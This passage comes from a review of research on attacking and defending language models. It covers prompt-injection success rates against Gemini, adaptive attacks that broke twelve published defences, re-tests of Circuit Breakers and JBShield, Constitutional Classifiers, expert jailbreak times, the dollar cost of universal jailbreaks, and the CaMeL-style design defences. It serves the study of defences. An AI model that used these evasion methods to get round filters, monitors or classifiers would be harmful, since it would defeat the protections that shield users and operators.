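The choice of attack mattered even more. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 on injections of this kind, the random-token attack's success rate in the calendar test fell from 98.6% to 0%, but the two attacks written by language models still succeeded 59.6% and 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues also had a fixed set of 1,799 prompts built against Gemini 2.0. These worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, and the team acknowledged that the 18% figure alone would have misled them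 about how robust the new model was.

### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

Many designers of language-model defences have relied on figures like that 18%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues complain that designers usually reuse a fixed list of old attacks or run a standard one such as GCG without adapting it. They attacked twelve well-known defences, choosing for each the methods they thought most likely to work. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

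The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning against jailbreak defences and two others. In this method, an attacking model proposes texts, receives a score for each and updates its weights. For AI agents that handle email, files and messages, they used a search in which a language model revises the best earlier attempts. They used gradients against only one defence, because they think gradient attacks on text are still unreliable.

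| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI | 90% |
| | PromptGuard | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
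| Relies on something hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95%, if the attacker knows the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The defences had different goals and Nasr and colleagues tested them on different tasks, so the rows are not a ranking. The results also depend on the model behind the defence. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise those rates too, but they did not test this.

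The results for GPT-5 Mini are also the clearest evidence against testing with fixed lists of attacks. The standard list had a 0% success rate against the model with no added defence, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A useless defence added to GPT-5 Mini would therefore have appeared perfect when tested with the standard list.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences but left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not change the plan and the attack was bound to fail. Such a failure is much better evidence of robustness, because the design would also stop any other injection that tried to change the plan.

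### Circuit Breakers from claim to re-test

Circuit Breakers had by then been through several rounds of testing. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that a defence does not need to recognise attacks if it takes away the model's ability to produce harmful text. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's internal activations on a text $x$, and $h'(x)$ those of the model in training. The training loss is

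$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),h'(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\big\|h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\big\|_2,$$

where $x_s$ is a harmful text, $x_r$ is an ordinary one, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations for harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text as they were. If a jailbreak gets the model to begin a harmful answer, its activations should then go off course and the answer should break down.

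Zou and colleagues measured success rates for nine kinds of attack and for harmful requests with no attack. On Llama 3 8B, their defense reduced the average from 38.1% to 3.8% and the rate for GCG from 44.5% to 2.5%. The best attack can still succeed much more often than average. On Mistral 7B, the other model they tested, it succeeded 23.3% of the time with the defense in place, against an average of 9.8%.

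One of the nine was an embedding attack, in which the attacker directly sets the numbers that the model would normally compute from real tokens, so gradients work much as they do on images. Zou and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change, but reported success rates of only 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. Rates this low would suggest a failing search if the target were an image classifier, but they are less certain evidence of one for a language model, because even an unlimited attack cannot make a model write something it has become unable to write, and Zou and colleagues had aimed to create that inability.

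A month later, Schwinn and Geisler showed in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) that the original embedding attack had failed because of a flaw in its search. The attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, which controls the size of each step. After three simple changes, it reached a 100% success rate on both released models, so they could still produce harmful text. It reached the same rate on three ordinary models. Schwinn and Geisler acknowledged that embedding attacks are unrealistic against a company's private model, where users can send only text. For such models, they recommend the attack as a check on other evaluations.

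Their result left open whether an attacker could defeat Circuit Breakers with text alone. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) suggested that this would be hard. It used a model trained to write many gibberish strings like GCG's, and succeeded on none of 100 requests against a version of Llama 2 with circuit breakers. On a larger set, it succeeded on 10 of 520, or about 2%. A year later, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with reinforcement learning. The tests used different requests and probably different models, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the 2% figure was clearly better evidence about gibberish strings than about text attacks in general.

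### JBShield and newer defences

JBShield detects jailbreaks by looking for two patterns in a model's internal activations. Its designers tested it against an adaptive version of GCG and reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) used a search that optimised for evading the detector as well as for a harmful answer. This attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, with a high of 53.4%. Against the full version of JBShield, which tries to counteract jailbreaks as well as detect them, the highest success rate was 30.7%.

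Derya and Sunar tried three designs before they had an attack that worked consistently. If they had stopped after the first, JBShield might have seemed to withstand a second adaptive test. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples did not stop the final attack, which suggests that the weakness was in the detector's design rather than in one unlucky setting.

They then proposed their own detector and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The 7% figure deserves more trust than JBShield's 0% because the same people had just broken a comparable defence. But they also designed the detector, and an outsider may find a better attack, as Derya and Sunar did with JBShield.

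### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget because text has no useful perturbation budget. Nasr and colleagues instead give the attacker large resources, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how many resources it takes to break. They accept defences that rely on computational hardness, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome them in a day.

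The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of an attacker's strength. Nasr and colleagues' search used at most 800 queries per scenario, while GCG uses 256,000 evaluations for one string. The tasks differ, and each query in the search also requires computation by the language model that writes the attacks. Even so, a few hundred well-chosen attempts may break a defence that seems safe because GCG would need millions of evaluations.

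The warning signs used for image models are also harder to interpret for language models. On images, allowing larger changes should never make a competent attack weaker. In Jain and colleagues' tests with the perplexity term, however, attacks succeeded 52% of the time with ten-token strings and 32% with 20-token strings. Each extra token gives the attacker more options but also greatly increases the number of combinations to search. Such a result still shows that the search is missing adversarial strings, but not that the defence is hiding them, because text searches often fail this way on their own.

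Attacks on language models are also hard to score. An evaluator can tell at once whether an image classifier has given the right label, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement, and most evaluators leave that to a word list or another model. Carlini and colleagues counted an answer as toxic if it contained a particular phrase, but in a few cases Vicuna used the phrase and then said it was joking. Nasr and colleagues' attacking model learned to earn high scores against StruQ by repeating a string many times, which showed little about the defence, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

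Graders can also miss real successes. Robust accuracy measured with a valid attack can only be too high, but an attack success rate from an unreliable grader can be wrong in either direction. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its jailbreak filter, which has a language model grade each request on a numerical scale, holds up well against adaptive attacks, but its threat model assumes that the judge of those attacks is reliable. Prompt injection is easier to score when the attacker wants a specific action. Shi and colleagues, for instance, counted a success only if Gemini called the function with the private data in it.

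People were also better than algorithms at attacking language models, at least until 2025, although nobody can compete with PGD by hand on images. When GCG failed on some requests to GPT-3.5 in 2023, one of its designers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request and got nearly all of them answered. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, more than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both groups of attacks covered, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

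That comparison favours the contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. But the search failed in nine scenarios where a contestant succeeded. If an attack breaks 69% of vulnerable systems, its failure raises an evaluator's confidence that a system is robust from 50% to about 76%, compared with 53% for ARCA. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, so a newer model might now find some of the weaknesses that only people found in 2025.

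## Is a breakable defence worth deploying around a language model?

Breaking a defence refutes the claim that it resists attack, but a company deciding whether to use it needs to know whether it will reduce harm enough to justify its cost. A filter that stops half of all attacks is not robust, but the company may still be better off with it if it is cheap and rarely blocks honest users. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and deliberately did not address whether those defences were still worth using.

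*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could judge whether a breakable defence is worth deploying. The developer estimates how much harm people would do without the AI system, then how much they would do with it, given how long it takes to get past the safeguards and how many people would spend that long. The difference is the risk that the system adds. A safeguard that every determined attacker can beat may still lower this risk a lot if most potential attackers give up first.

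### Repeated attempts and bans

Suppose a defence cuts an attacker's chance of success to 10% per attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-0.1)^n.$$

The attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% at seven attempts and reaches about 90% at 22. If each attempt takes a minute, the defence delays the attacker by less than half an hour.

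Now suppose the operator also monitors for attacks, so that each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a 20% chance of ending in a ban and a 70% chance of neither. The attacker can simply try again after "neither", so only the other two outcomes matter:

$$\Pr(\text{success before a ban})=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.2}=\frac13.$$

The filter is no better than before, but two attackers in three now lose their account before they get anything.

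An attacker who can open new accounts regains much of the chance of success that a ban removes. With six accounts the chance is $1-(2/3)^6$, or about 91%, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to get another account. Requiring a verified identity or a new payment card is a larger obstacle than requiring a free email address. The calculation also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts. They may learn from a refusal what to change, and their later attempts may then succeed more than 10% of the time.

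Bans help less against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to be a customer. Someone who hides instructions in an email can send it to thousands of people, so an attack that works on only 10% of the assistants that read it can still succeed many times without a second attempt.

### How much training and a warning protected Gemini

Google faced this problem with Gemini, which can read a user's email and calendar. Shi and colleagues tried to make the model itself better at ignoring injected instructions. They created varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools, then used their own attacks to produce thousands of successful injections. For each injection, they generated a response that ignored it and did what the user had asked. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function from the tests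 but not the calendar function.

The table gives attack success rates before and after this training, with attacks optimised separately against each model. In every case the attacker wanted the user's passport number.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (a language model writes and revises many candidate texts) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
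| Actor-critic (one model writes, another suggests improvements) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall was 47 percentage points, compared with 74 points (from 92% to 18%) on the old prompts written for Gemini 2.0. The training clearly helped, but it did little against TAP in the calendar scenario. One possible reason is that the model had not trained on the calendar function, though beam search failed completely in the same scenario. Shi and colleagues also suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general capability made it more responsive to attacks written in ordinary language.

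A much simpler defence did better against TAP. It adds a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal the user's private information. With the warning, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5. The combination did slightly better than the roughly 10% (94.6% × 10.8%) expected if the warning and the fine-tuning had worked independently, but most of the protection came from the warning.

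The warning may not work as well outside this test. Shi and colleagues think it probably overfits to a simple setting in which the attacker needs only one extra function call. The warning could also interfere when a user wants the assistant to give a passport number to an airline.

Suppose that 10,000 assistants read the same injected calendar entry. About 9,460 of them would leak the passport number at a leak rate of 94.6%, and about 620 would at 6.2%. The second system would still be insecure, but it would have prevented 93% of the leaks. The drawbacks would also be small, because the warning adds only a short text to each prompt, and Shi and colleagues found that the training caused no noticeable loss in the model's other abilities.

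Creating a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10. But the tests had no rate limits or monitoring and left out the additional safeguards that Google puts around the public product, so the success rates apply to the model alone.

### Secrecy and layers of filters

Some defences rely on the attacker not knowing how they work. Attackers who knew how an image detector worked could succeed often instead of rarely. Secrecy helped MELON, a defence against prompt injection, less. MELON runs the model once as normal and again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the same data. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the instruction probably came from the data, so MELON raises an alarm.

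Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON using a search that was given no information about the second run, and succeeded 76% of the time. Some of the injections happened to work only when the user's real request was present. When the search was given full details of MELON, it was able to target this property, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the defence secret therefore raised the share of attacks that failed from 5% to 24%, which is a real gain, but about three in four attacks still succeeded.

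The same search also usually got past filters that scan text for attacks. It had access to each filter's confidence score, which a real service could hide, but contestants with less feedback still produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate ones.

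Adding a second filter helps less against an attacker who searches for texts that both filters miss. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%, but that figure doesn't hold for attacks chosen to evade both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, and conclude that stacking filters does not solve the underlying problem. They still consider filters useful because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

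### Hours needed to break deployed classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on what filters achieve when a company invests heavily in them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described two filters around its Claude models, one reading the user's input and the other the model's output. Anthropic wrote rules for what content was and wasn't allowed, and used language models to turn them into training examples. The main aim was to block universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject rather than a single request.

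That first version required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Anthropic, developed successors that need less computation. They paid people to attack each system and try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious break if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as a complete break if it got answers that detailed to all eight.

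| System | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Complete breaks | Time to find a break | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (complete) | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (complete) | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average (serious) | 0.036% |
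| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (serious) | 0.050% |

The final version first runs a check on the model's internal activations, which takes very little compute, and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. It uses 3.5% as much compute as the system in the first row. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the check and the larger classifier were less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers, so combining them helped more. But they measured this on a fixed collection of about 7,000 earlier attack exchanges, and an attacker who targets both parts might find more of the mistakes they share.

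It is much clearer that the new system costs less than that it is more secure. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious breaks on average, and chance alone would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The lack of a complete break is even weaker evidence, since the first system's rate would have produced only about 1.1 complete breaks on average, and none about a third of the time. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, but one person with a new idea could change the result. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two filters in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

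Refusing 0.05% of traffic means refusing one exchange in 2,000, or 5,000 a day on a service with ten million daily exchanges. Nearly all of those refusals might affect people who meant no harm. Many operators would accept this rate for a filter that blocks help with weapons that could kill thousands, but it would be harder to justify for one that stops rude jokes.

### What outside testers found

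The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures safeguards by how long its experts take to get past them. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on the first model and more than seven hours on the second. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

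Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, times for the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed the gains in protection mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, not to models becoming more intelligent. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

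These times are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the attackers, questions and standards of success differed. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but a novice may not have to develop one, because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the company blocks it. The experts broke the first model in AISI's comparison in 10 minutes because they used a weakness that was already public.

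Automation could also make expert time less important. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Computing costs and how quickly the operator notices thousands of suspicious queries would limit an attacker with such a tool more than expert time would.

### The price of a jailbreak, and the weakest model

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, estimates attackers' costs in dollars. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*) tested four leading models on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 components and tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject area. They also tried 500 combinations that experts had put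 together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

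The last two figures are statistical lower limits. If 1,000 tries find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so an attacker who kept going might find something. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are often stronger, so the $14,000 is best read as the price of one kind of search. This omission probably explains much of the difference from AISI, whose experts develop new attacks and had broken every system they tried.

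The low prices are more informative than the high ones. An attacker could actually break Grok 4.5 for about $58, or for $24 if they were only interested in cyberattacks. Given how many expert combinations succeeded, a skilled attacker would probably pay even less. Timm and colleagues say other companies already use defences that would close these gaps.

If one model refuses, an attacker can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that the safety of the whole market therefore depends on its weakest models. A strong safeguard still reduces the harm that a company's own product does, but the benefit to society is smaller if attackers can get the same help elsewhere for $58. Models with public weights make this worse, because users can switch off any filters.

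AISI nevertheless sees value in safeguards that will not last. The strongest models usually gain a dangerous ability first, and it becomes cheap and widespread only later. Good safeguards on those models can delay misuse in the meantime, giving governments and defenders an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare. The delay has to be long enough for them to use, though. A safeguard that takes seven hours to jailbreak could delay misuse by months only if it were combined with bans, quick repairs and the reluctance of most attackers to spend even seven hours.

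### Limiting what injected text can do

All of these safeguards depend on attacks failing often enough. One kind of safeguard is a "wrapper" that rewrites each input before the model reads it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that if the space of inputs is connected, a wrapper cannot at once be continuous, leave safe inputs unchanged and make every output strictly safe.

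The basic argument is short. Let $f(x)$ measure how harmful the model's output is on input $x$, with outputs below a threshold $\tau$ counting as safe. If some inputs are safe and others are not, and the space has no gaps, there is a point $z$ on the boundary with $f(z)=\tau$. Safe inputs lie arbitrarily close to $z$, and the wrapper $D$ leaves all of them unchanged. Because $D$ is continuous, it has to leave $z$ unchanged too:

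$$D(z)=z,\qquad f(D(z))=\tau.$$

The output at $z$ is therefore not strictly safe. This matters less to an operator than it may seem, because an output exactly at the threshold is only barely unsafe. Text consists of separate tokens, but Bhatt and colleagues prove a version of the result for that case too. They also show, under stronger assumptions, that some clearly unsafe inputs remain. Their result does not rule out better training, a defence that sacrifices some usefulness, or a change to the system around the model.

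Debenedetti and colleagues took the last route in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, accepts that injected text may fool a model and limits what can happen when it does. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts, which work as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads emails, web pages or other untrusted data.
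2. A second, "quarantined" model reads the untrusted data and extracts values from it, such as a date or an account number. It cannot use tools or give the planner instructions.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a fixed policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in the landlord's latest email, which an attacker has tampered with. If the attacker added an instruction to forward the user's passwords, it has no effect, because the program contains no such step. But the attacker could still change the account number that the quarantined model extracts. To prevent this, a policy can use the labels to block payment to any account number that comes from an email unless the user confirms it.

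This protection holds only if the interpreter and its policies are correct, so the evidence for security comes mainly from checking the design. Tests are useful for finding mistakes in it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python's flexible features make it hard to analyse how information flows through a program, which could cause such mistakes.

### What design limits cost

The largest independent test of CaMeL covers 15 open models, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested them on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data.

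| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 |

CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that had worked, and 17 of its 20 failures came from a single model. It also lost more than half of the useful work, mostly because small models write code poorly. On one model, 68% of runs never produced a working program. Each failure led to repeated repair attempts, which used more tokens. Together, the lost work and the repair attempts raised the tokens used per completed task under attack from about 56,000 without a defence to about 344,000 with CaMeL.

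Stronger models should do better. In one family of models, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% for the smallest to 3.3% for the largest, although Xu and colleagues found no clear trend across all 15 models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo with CaMeL as "comparatively modest". *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, a much larger model, CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for the median task.

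Agents that operate a computer through its screen need more planning. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the CaMeL defence raised output over 17 tasks from about 13,000 to 456,000 tokens and added $5.40 in fees. An extra check against misleading screen content brought the total to $11.57. A company might pay this to protect an agent that moves money, but not one that sorts photographs.

A defence that lets an agent complete more of its tasks can look like the better choice in tests with prepared attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks in new test cases succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. The attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only 40 cases, with three successes against PromptArmor and one against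 CaMeL. Attackers who adapt to a filter could also succeed far more often, as they did against the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, whereas adapting to CaMeL should help them much less.

That advantage depends on using the whole design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control that borrowed CaMeL's main principle but only checked the commands an agent was about to run, and this had almost no effect on the success of attacks. Another control, Progent, cut the number of useful tasks completed by 64% to 75% on three of four models. These results apply only to the adaptations in that test, but they show that a company can deploy such a defence and get little protection if the adaptation is poor.

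Xu and colleagues designed CapLite to avoid relying on a model to write the program. Ordinary code uses the tool descriptions to identify actions that can change something, such as sending a message or making a payment. The model must list every such action it plans to take before it reads any untrusted data. The code then allows an action only if its recipient, amount or other important detail appears in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the system used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1% of tasks when there was no attack, largely because small models left necessary actions out of their plans.

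CapLite's guarantee covers who receives a message but not its content. Injected text can still influence the body of an email, a date or the answer the user reads. An attacker could therefore get an assistant to recommend a bad hotel, though not to book one the user had not named. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 test cases per model from their security results because the attacker's only goal in them was to insert a sentence into the final answer. For an assistant that mostly summarises and advises, much of the possible harm lies in the content of its answers, and the operator still has to rely on training, warnings and filters to reduce it.
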